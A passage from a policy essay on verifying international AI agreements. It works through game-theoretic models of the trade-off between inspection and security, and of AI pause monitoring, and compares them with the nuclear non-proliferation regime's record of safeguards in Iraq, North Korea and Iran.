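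The illustrative values above fit a case where the total is 10 and a conflict gives A 8 and B 1, so that conflict destroys a surplus of 1. Once newly armed, B can expect 5. The security requirement then becomes

1 + 0.9Wᴬ − 0.05 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≤ 10

so Wᴬ can be at most about 8.66. In other words, inspections may improve A's prospects in a conflict by no more than 0.66.

Whether a deal is possible now depends on how much military advantage each gain in detection brings. Suppose A's own intelligence detects cheating 10% of the time, and only inspections can raise that rate. Suppose also that each additional ten percentage points makes conflict worth a fixed amount more to A and the same amount less to B.

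| Value that shifts to A per ten points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 29% | 76% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 36% | 32% | No |

In the bottom row, access that detects less than 36% of cheating does not deter B, and access that detects more than 32% tempts A to exploit what it learns. No level of access meets both requirements, even though both states would gain from a deal. The detection rate needed to deter B rises with each row because a stronger A insists on a larger share, which leaves less to reward B.

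The top row shows that, in the paper's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing useful in a conflict, however tempting cheating may be. B can open up until any cheating would almost certainly be caught. A's response might still be slow, but no slower than if there were no deal. A rapid breakout therefore does not by itself rule out an agreement. The obstacle is that A cannot credibly promise to ignore military secrets its inspectors see.

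A state may therefore refuse inspectors even if it has nothing illegal to hide, as Iraq did before the 2003 war. A state that is cheating can also cite security as an excuse, so the other side cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the state is cheating.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling the bombs. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants that work slowly. To check the assembly ban, they might need to visit many military bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to the ban.

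Inspections also do less harm to a country if its press already reports on military affairs and civilian firms own the sites. On this reasoning, a commercial data centre would be easier to open to inspectors than one run by an army, and the MIRI draft's lighter rules for military and intelligence sites make some sense. But those rules also weaken monitoring at the sites where a state would most want to hide violations.

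A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this works only if both sides trust the inspector. A state may fear that the inspector will be biased or infiltrated by spies, as United Nations inspections in Iraq reportedly were by American intelligence. An international agency would help with an AI treaty between the United States and China only if both governments believed it could keep each one's secrets from the other.

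The paper's historical evidence comes from Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but they are a small number of cases. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that vary widely to test how broadly the theory applies. They did not estimate how often the trade-off, rather than something else, prevented a deal.

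### Where AI compute falls

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how the technology affects the trade-off. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they focus on how easily an outsider can tell the two apart and how many different uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy. If military and civilian uses look alike, outsiders need more information to detect cheating. Inspectors who come to look at one use may also learn about many others if the technology is widely used.

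They apply the two questions to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. The table gives examples of each combination of answers.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restrict what inspectors may see |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states need close inspection but can usually tolerate it | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

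Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". The only agreement in that zone, the treaty banning biological weapons, has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall into it too, because outsiders may be unable to tell a military system from a civilian one without seeing its inner workings, and because many other military and commercial systems will depend on AI.

AI compute clearly has many uses. The same cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so an inspector who measured what the cluster was doing could learn about all of them. Whether outsiders can tell these uses apart is less clear, because it depends on what the agreement limits.

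A ban on military uses of compute would fall in the dead zone, since a data centre looks the same from orbit whatever its chips are doing. A limit on cluster size would be closer to the limits on warships, since inspectors would have to measure how much computing power a state has but could ignore its purpose. This is an argument for simple hardware caps, even though they also restrict harmless work.

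The nuclear comparison also has limits. States could open reactors and enrichment plants to inspectors partly because these sites revealed little about the rest of their armed forces, but chips are not separated from other military activity in the same way.

No one has tested the theory directly on AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that serve only as components of weapons, and they give microprocessors as an example. They also describe the effect of technology with all else equal, and do not claim that it determines whether states cooperate. To get around the dead zone, they suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they have, for instance through an agreement not to use it for certain attacks. But a victim could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be little help against a system whose first use might be decisive.

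### How better analysis can shrink the room for agreement

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring technology can make agreements harder to reach. He imagines a fairly modest deal in which the United States and China may not start any training run above a given size unless they declare it in advance and let a joint body monitor it. The deal sets no cap, and each side wants only to avoid surprises.

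Even this deal would require records of how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. A rival could use these records to estimate how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Reports that seem harmless individually might together reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, particularly if an analyst combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A government that hands over data must also consider what a rival's future AI systems could infer from it.

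Daley describes the result as a feedback loop:

1. A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, its rival is less sure that it is complying.
3. Better analysis makes up some of the difference, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data.
4. The state that provides the data prepares for the worst and restricts it further, while its rival asks for more.
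5. In each capital, opponents of the deal point to the remaining doubt and demand a stricter standard of proof, which requires still more access.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis raises both the chance of detection and the military value of what A learns. The room for agreement grows if detection improves faster than military value, and shrinks if it improves more slowly. In the worked example above, a deal is no longer possible when the advantage that comes with each ten points of detection rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

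Daley does not measure which grows faster, so his argument shows only that better analysis can hurt. The argument also applies mainly to data that a state agrees to hand over. If AI helps a government learn more from satellite images it already collects, the government can monitor its rival better without asking for access.

An earlier article by Vaynman, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), separates these effects. It judges that small satellites make agreements more likely because they work without anyone's consent. AI also speeds up a state's own intelligence work, but the article expects it to make agreements less likely overall, mainly because a state that uses AI to monitor a rival will find it hard to prove what its tools can and cannot extract. The article calls such proof "demonstrable control". A fixed camera offers quite a lot of it because both sides can agree on where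 it points and how sharp its picture is. A human inspector offers less because the hosts can confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot check what the inspector remembers.

Daley would build on this by having the monitored state verify exactly what the monitors collect, keep and pass on, which he calls "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that anyone could do so for a whole regime against a major power's intelligence services. He also wants joint tests of monitoring equipment to begin before governments commit to treaty positions. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not break it.

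### Why a pause gets harder to police

In the models so far, A faces the same task in the hundredth period as in the first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) drops this assumption to model a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. Both countries stop making their systems more capable but continue safety research.

The follower starts six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is because about 81% of its progress initially comes from picking up the leader's advances, and it has less to pick up as the gap closes. Once the gap has closed, it depends on its own slower research.

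During the pause, neither side gets ahead, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, the speed that a secret programme could reach doubles every year. A follower that cheated on the first day would catch up in 12 months. If it waited until month 12, it would need 8.61 months, and at month 24 only 5.74. The response window shrinks even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same. (Gan measures the window from the moment cheating begins, so discovery has to happen within it.)

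Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. If m is the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret programme, in discoveries per month, and w is the response window in months, deterring a cheat requires

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w.

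Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race. Monitoring costs each of them 27 × m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. The two limits meet when the response window is

0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it at month 18.9. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would exceed the agreement's value to either country.

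The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change from the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
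| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never possible |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. The game no longer applies after that, because a cheater could not catch up before the pause ended.

Matched safety research helps because it makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable. Cheating becomes less attractive, and both countries will accept higher monitoring costs to prevent it. A more equal rival makes agreement harder because it relies less on the leader's discoveries and can catch up by itself. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Starting an agreement would then depend on cheaper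 monitoring. At half the original cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, which is short enough for an agreement to start.

The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, because Gan takes the speed of progress, the follower's lag and the risks of a race from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and chooses the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Gan also warns that the dates are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. Plan A's five-year pause would run far beyond month 18.9, but this shows only that its designers would have to find ways to make the window shrink more slowly. The most direct way would be to restrict the supply of new chips, since the window shrinks only because compute grows.

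The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In the main example, governments see only a moderate risk. The scenario's own figures put the chance of catastrophe at 80% in a race and 2.3% after a full 36-month pause. If governments believed those figures, the leader would at first rather let a cheating rival get ahead than restart the race. Its threat to respond would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation would then be possible until month 10.4. A greater shared danger can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it gives both sides more reason to want one.

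Deterrence in this game is also a weak form of protection. At the start of the pause, monitoring that just deters the follower would catch a secret programme in time only 32% of the time. That is enough for a government that calculates as the model assumes. A reckless one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take

ln(10) / 12 ≈ 0.19

discoveries a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

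Gan's model is probably too optimistic about the price of monitoring, because it counts money and staff but leaves out the security lost through transparency, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. If the secrets each country lost through monitoring were always worth as much to it as the money it spent, the effect would be the same as doubling the price, and no agreement would be possible even at the start.

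### Light monitoring of the leaders

Coe and Vaynman's main model is a better fit for a leader monitoring a less advanced state than for two leaders monitoring each other. Only B can cheat by arming in secret, so A and B resemble a member of the NPT+ club and a state outside it, and the reward that A gives B resembles the club's compensation. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm. They note that a deal may then restrain only one of them, which is roughly what a non-proliferation-style regime does.

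If neither state is to arm, the same surplus has to reward both. Suppose each has the temptation of 0.31 from the earlier example and the surplus is still 1. A deal without inspections then requires

0.31 / (0.1 + 0.9τᴬ) + 0.31 / (0.1 + 0.9τᴮ) ≤ 0.9

where τᴬ and τᴮ are the chances that each state's cheating comes to light in a given period. If both chances are equal, each must be at least 65%, compared with 27% when only one state could arm. Closer monitoring of one state allows lighter monitoring of the other, but only up to a point. Even if one side's cheating were certain to come to light, the other's would still need a detection chance of 47%. With a larger surplus the figures would be lower. The appendix also shows that if inspections would expose too much about either state, that alone can prevent an open deal, so one leader with sensitive data centres could be enough.

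Gan's game applies one monitoring level to both countries, so it cannot compare light monitoring of one with close monitoring of the other. It also doesn't settle which country needs closer monitoring. The main example suggests it is the follower, because a cheating follower could catch up in less and less time, while the follower would always have 12 months to respond to a cheating leader. But in another version, growing compute helps a cheating leader too. By month 24, the follower would have only 3.86 months to respond to the leader, while the leader would have 5.74 months to respond to the follower. Deterring the leader would then take about one and a half times as much monitoring as deterring the follower.

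The most important number is the probability that light monitoring would catch a leading state, and neither model can supply it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites an analysis in which monitors could detect a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure applies to finding a facility, not to detecting a forbidden training run inside a known one. The study cautions that the figure rests on a single analysis and that it did not look closely at active concealment. It also does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what would happen after one caught the other.

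A stable agreement may also be dangerous. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the states care about their shares and the costs of arming and conflict, and no accident can harm both of them. A deal that stopped other states from developing advanced AI while the leaders continued could therefore count as a success in the model, even if the leaders' own systems were the greatest danger. Gan includes a shared catastrophe, but only for a pause that binds both countries.

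More monitoring of the leaders in an AI race may not make them more cautious at every stage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything. Verification can discourage reckless moves while both sides are far from the finish. Near the end, however, the slower side can learn from verification that it is about to lose, and may then release an unsafe system in a last attempt to win. The paper's remedy is to pair verification with a way to share the prize, so that the side that falls behind loses less by holding back.

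## Whom the nuclear non-proliferation regime inspects, and what it has missed

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is the main historical case of a two-class agreement with only light monitoring of its leading states. It can't establish how often such monitoring would catch a leader cheating, because the NPT doesn't limit how many bombs the five recognised weapon states may build, so inspectors there have no forbidden weapons programme to look for. The regime's history is better evidence on whether such an agreement can last and whether closer inspection of all other states keeps the technology from spreading.

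### How safeguards work

A member without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The work then goes roughly as follows:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the building.
2. Plant operators record what comes in and what goes out, and the state reports these accounts to the agency.
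3. Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that on their next visit they can tell whether anyone has moved anything.
4. Inspectors return to count, weigh and sample the material, and compare the results with the accounts.

These are routine inspections. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, also lists special inspections, for cases where the agency considers a state's information inadequate. The agency has very rarely asked for one.

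To check the accounts, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and has 541 kg at the end. Then 9 kg is missing. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", meaning it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from that much. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

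The missing 9 kg might be a diversion, or it might be an error in measurement. A very large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can handle 8,000 kg a year. If the standard error of its accounts were 1% of that, it would come to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, while raising false alarms only 5% of the time, inspectors would need a standard error of about

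8 / 3.3 ≈ 2.4 kg,

or 0.03% of the plant's throughput. Seals and cameras make up for some of this imprecision, because inspectors don't have to measure again what they know nobody has touched.

The agency also aims to notice a diversion within about one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

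An AI agreement would need similar numbers for how much unauthorised computing matters and how quickly inspectors must detect it. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object. But while plutonium used in a bomb is missing from the store, a chip can run a forbidden training job without leaving its rack. An inventory could therefore confirm that no chips had been moved without revealing how they had been used.

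Within these rules, the agency decides how closely to watch each state. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how staff estimate the time a state would need to complete each possible path to a significant quantity. They call a path near-term if it would take two years or less and long-term if it would take five or more. Short paths and those involving the most sensitive materials get more inspections. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state that can arm quickly needs closer watching.

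By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all without nuclear weapons, and planned to consider the weapon states later. An AI regime that applied the same principle to every state would inspect the United States and China most closely.

### What the weapon states show inspectors

In 1967, while diplomats were still negotiating the NPT, President Lyndon Johnson offered to let inspectors into American civilian nuclear plants. West Germany, Japan and others had complained that inspections would burden their industries and might expose commercial secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. All five recognised weapon states eventually signed voluntary offer agreements, under which a state lists facilities, leaving out military sites, and the IAEA chooses which, if any, to inspect.

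The table shows how the IAEA divided its effort in 2018. The figures come from *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), and days in the field include travel and rest.

| Type of agreement | States | Facilities under safeguards | Days in the field | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 174 | 687 | 12,076.5 | 89% |
| Specific items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | 23 | 787.5 | 6% |
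| Voluntary offer | 5 | 11 | 747.5 | 5% |

The five weapon states had offered 417 facilities, from which the agency selected 11 and inspected nine. The United States offered 292, and the agency selected one and spent 33 days on it. In Russia it selected one of 22 and spent 14 days. The agency spent 1,867 days on Iran, two and a half times as many as on all five weapon states together. Total effort seems to have changed little since 2018, when it was 13,611.5 days. Nuclear Engineering International reports just over 14,000 days for 2023.

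Inspectors examine the few sites they select closely, averaging 68 days at each. That is about four times the average under comprehensive agreements, partly because the selected sites include enrichment plants and large stores of plutonium. The IAEA selects sites for reasons that have little to do with suspicion. It considers whether a visit would fulfil another agreement, give inspectors practice with new methods or equipment, or save work later by checking material before it goes to a state under comprehensive safeguards. A weapon state may also withdraw material from safeguards on terms set out in its agreement. The agency reported that no material was withdrawn in 2018 from selected sites in France, Russia, Britain or the United States, but did not include China in that statement.

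The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect the difference in access. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use. For the five weapon states, it concluded only that material in "selected facilities" had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as the agreement allowed. According to a European Union statement on the 2025 results, 75 states again received the full conclusion, while the agency was still evaluating another 63.

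Leading AI states could make a similar offer by listing some commercial data centres for inspection. Inspectors could then test their equipment on real machines, and companies in other countries would have less reason to complain that only they were inspected. But inspectors would learn nothing about the data centres left off the list.

### The programme inspectors missed in Iraq

Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked that declared material was where the state said it was. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive agreement. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared plants and doing some of the secret work in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

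Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon and had hidden the extent of its progress from American intelligence. Routine inspection of declared sites and a superpower's intelligence had therefore both failed to show how far the programme had advanced, even though it took years and needed large industrial plants.

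The IAEA's main remedy was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It must also let inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can take swabs there, which may reveal traces of enriched uranium long after the state has removed the enrichment equipment. The IAEA says that without the protocol it cannot credibly assure anyone that a state has no undeclared programme.

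The protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force. Syria did not have one in 2007, when Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour that the agency later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. All five weapon states have protocols, but the agency uses these mainly to collect information that helps it judge other states, for example about exports. In 2018 it made 183 visits under the protocols' extra powers, 41 of them in Iran and two in the weapon states, both in France.

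An AI agreement under which inspectors audited only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. To cover undeclared ones, inspectors would need the right to visit warehouses, factories and perhaps military bases on suspicion, and leading states have the strongest reasons to refuse such access.

### Why Iraq still resisted after it had stopped

Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Iraq's fear that inspections would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein, which the US government was covertly trying to do. The CIA had people in the inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

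In Iraq, the sites that mattered most for verification also mattered most for Saddam's survival. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work, but a search would also have shown how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and running his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

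Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. Iraq had concealed things before, and outsiders had learned much of what they knew only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. By 2002, American intelligence agencies were treating the lack of evidence as what they would expect if Iraq was hiding its weapons well. The United States invaded the following year and found no weapons of mass destruction.

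Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspectors and there would have been no war. The recordings are good evidence that Saddam feared the inspections. The claim about the war is harder to establish, since Washington also wanted Saddam gone and Iraq hoped to rearm. Still, the case shows that refusing inspectors is weak evidence that a state is hiding weapons.

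### North Korea and the limits of detection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. Within months, inspectors' chemical analysis suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production in 1994. After that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

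The inspectors' early warning therefore gave other governments nearly four years between the expulsion and the test. They used the time for talks and pressure, but none was willing to take military action, which could have led to a war that killed enormous numbers of people in South Korea.

The agency's later work on North Korea shows what remote monitoring can detect when a state refuses all access. In 2018, the IAEA used satellite images and open sources to watch the reactor at Yongbyon. It inferred when the reactor was running, and judged that the steam plant at a nearby laboratory had not run long enough for the laboratory to reprocess a full load of fuel. It could say only that the size and layout of a building near Pyongyang were "not inconsistent with" an enrichment plant. Without entering these sites, the agency could not confirm what was happening inside. A hidden data centre would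 be at least as hard to identify from above, because many ordinary businesses also run large data centres.

### Iran's deal and its end

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers was meant to combine tight limits with unusually close inspection. Its requirements supplemented Iran's ordinary safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran agreed to keep enrichment at or below 3.67%, reduce its stock of enriched uranium, apply the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

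Inspectors carried out 385 inspections in Iran in 2018. They had found Iran within the nuclear deal's main limits when the United States withdrew that May and reimposed sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol, in February 2021. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in on June 22. By November, earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran were back in force, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025).

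Access has since shrunk further. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had not damaged. In a February 2026 letter, which the IAEA (2026) later quoted, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under continuing threats. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of that month. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that, as of November, the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant.

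The biggest gap concerns the most dangerous material. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) gives Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% as 440.9 kg. If all of it is at 60%, it contains

440.9 × 0.6 / 25 ≈ 10.6

significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, and by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. Nor did the agency know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had been due to visit on the day the attacks began.

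Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it learned confidential. A state that wanted a bomb could make the same complaint in bad faith, but any government considering an AI treaty will have noticed that Iran had given inspectors detailed information about sites that two other states then bombed.

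Some AI proposals rely on force. MIRI's draft would permit strikes on data centres after a serious violation, and Plan A would place new data centres where a rival could destroy them. In Iran, air strikes wrecked the known enrichment plants but also ended the monitoring that had shown how much material Iran had and where it kept it. An attack on a data centre could also leave inspectors knowing less if the owner moved the surviving chips and closed its other sites to them.

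### What the two classes have cost

In return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons, other states were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology and, under Article VI, negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Argentina criticized the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

Article VI, the NPT's disarmament article, sets no deadline and gives inspectors no role. Scheinman (2021) describes members as divided into rigid camps, with some regarding slow disarmament as a sign of bad faith and others attributing it to relations between the major powers. Both camps have evidence. The world's arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, largely through cuts by Washington and Moscow outside the NPT, but all five recognised weapon states still have nuclear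 weapons and China is building more. Inspectors could not settle the argument without an agreed measure of good faith. An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by giving the leaders in AI a verifiable obligation with a deadline.

Unequal rules also gave India a reason to stay out. Another was China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. India tested its own bomb in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. But the United States later came to want India as a partner, and in 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and admit inspectors to the civilian ones. In 2018 inspectors spent 511.5 days there, more than in any recognised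 weapon state.

The United States made exceptions for other friendly countries too. From 1969 it largely stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT, on the understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon. In the 1980s, while Pakistan was helping the United States arm rebels against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, American presidents certified year after year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which allowed aid to continue despite strong evidence of a weapons programme. None of the three countries had joined the treaty, so they did not violate it, but the United States had set aside its own non-proliferation policy for something it wanted more at the time. The members of an NPT+ club would face the same temptation whenever a useful ally bought more chips than the rules allowed.

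### How much of the restraint comes from the regime

India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons since the NPT opened for signature in 1968. Israel probably did so shortly before. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states today. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons.

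CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has left the NPT, and adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is true as far as anyone knows, though North Korea probably separated some of its plutonium while still a member, and Iraq might have produced weapons if it had not invaded Kuwait.

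These counts don't show what the treaty caused. States that never wanted a bomb gave up little by joining, so members would have built fewer weapons than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, try to correct for this. They estimate each state's willingness to accept such commitments from its record of joining treaties, then compare members with non-members that seemed similarly willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's summary, Fuhrmann and Lupu give two reasons: the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing, which makes the consequences of cheating more serious, and it affects politics inside member states.

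Their method removes some of the bias, but a government's past treaty decisions can't fully reveal whether it privately wants a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies of the question, with varying results, and questions whether statistics can answer it. Nearly every country has now joined the treaty, so few non-members remain for comparison, and four of those have nuclear weapons. Even a reliable estimate would measure the effect of joining the treaty as a whole, without isolating the effect of inspections.

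Many states had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister who thought that building a bomb would be "stupid" because Brazil had no threats. Japan and West Germany faced threats but had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan began weapons programmes despite American support, but stopped under American pressure, which was effective because they depended on the United States for their security.

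In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman explain the regime mainly by superpower pressure. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other states from getting the bomb, after seeing early on how proliferation disrupted their own alliances. On this account, the common descriptions of the regime as a cartel and as a bargain are both partly right. The superpowers coerce states that resist, but coercing every state would be too burdensome, so the terms must also be good enough for most states to comply willingly.

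Coe and Vaynman support this with evidence from the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. An episode from 1977 fits their account. Soviet officials warned Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the warning, and joint pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the site. South Africa had not joined the NPT, so this was light monitoring backed by the power of other states. The programme continued despite the cancelled test and produced its first bomb within a few years.

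Pressure may also work better when the evidence is slightly ambiguous. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a government caught cheating is more likely to return to compliance if it can deny the cheating, because backing down then does it less political harm at home. Nuclear technology makes denial plausible because it has civilian uses. AI chips also have civilian uses, so a state could describe a forbidden training run as commercial research and quietly end it. The same excuse would make it harder to persuade other governments to apply pressure.

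Judging by the record, inspections seem to make the regime's other parts work better but to be weak without them. They can reassure neighbours that don't want to arm, and help powerful states decide which countries to press and how urgently. Inspections could not restrain North Korea once it was willing to accept isolation, and they did not keep the United States in the Iran deal.

### Which conditions AI shares

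AI has some of the features that made nuclear control possible. Two countries are far ahead of the rest, the most advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, and the leading countries have something valuable to offer states that hold back.

Superpower collusion is harder to find in AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany and from most of their own allies. The United States now aims its chip controls mainly at China, the other leading AI state, while companies in both countries compete for customers elsewhere. The two governments may share an interest in keeping AI that can design weapons away from terrorists. So far that is a much weaker basis for joint enforcement than the superpowers had in 1968, when they had just negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

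Security guarantees may also achieve less in an AI agreement than they did in the nuclear one. The United States could protect Japan with nuclear weapons that Japan did not own, but AI brings economic as well as military power, and a promise of military protection would not make up for the lack of an AI industry. An AI agreement would therefore have to rely more on compensation.

There may also be much less time to respond to a violation of an AI agreement. Producing uranium or plutonium for bombs requires large plants and usually takes years, whereas a state that already had enough chips could train a forbidden model in months. It could also copy a finished model in minutes, which is impossible with a warhead. An AI agreement would probably fail if the response took as long as the time between North Korea's expulsion of inspectors and its first nuclear test.

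The NPT, signed in 1968, also came after all five recognised weapon states had tested bombs, and the remaining task was to keep the number of such states small. Its safeguards have never restrained the weapons programme of a leading state. If the gravest danger in AI comes from systems that the leading developers have yet to build, the NPT offers no example of how to prevent it.

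## When great powers have accepted inspection

The NPT does not require its leading states to accept inspection, but other agreements have limited the weapons of major powers, sometimes with foreign inspectors in their territory. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that none of these is a clear precedent for verifiable limits on AI. In their reading, major powers have never agreed to verified restrictions on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

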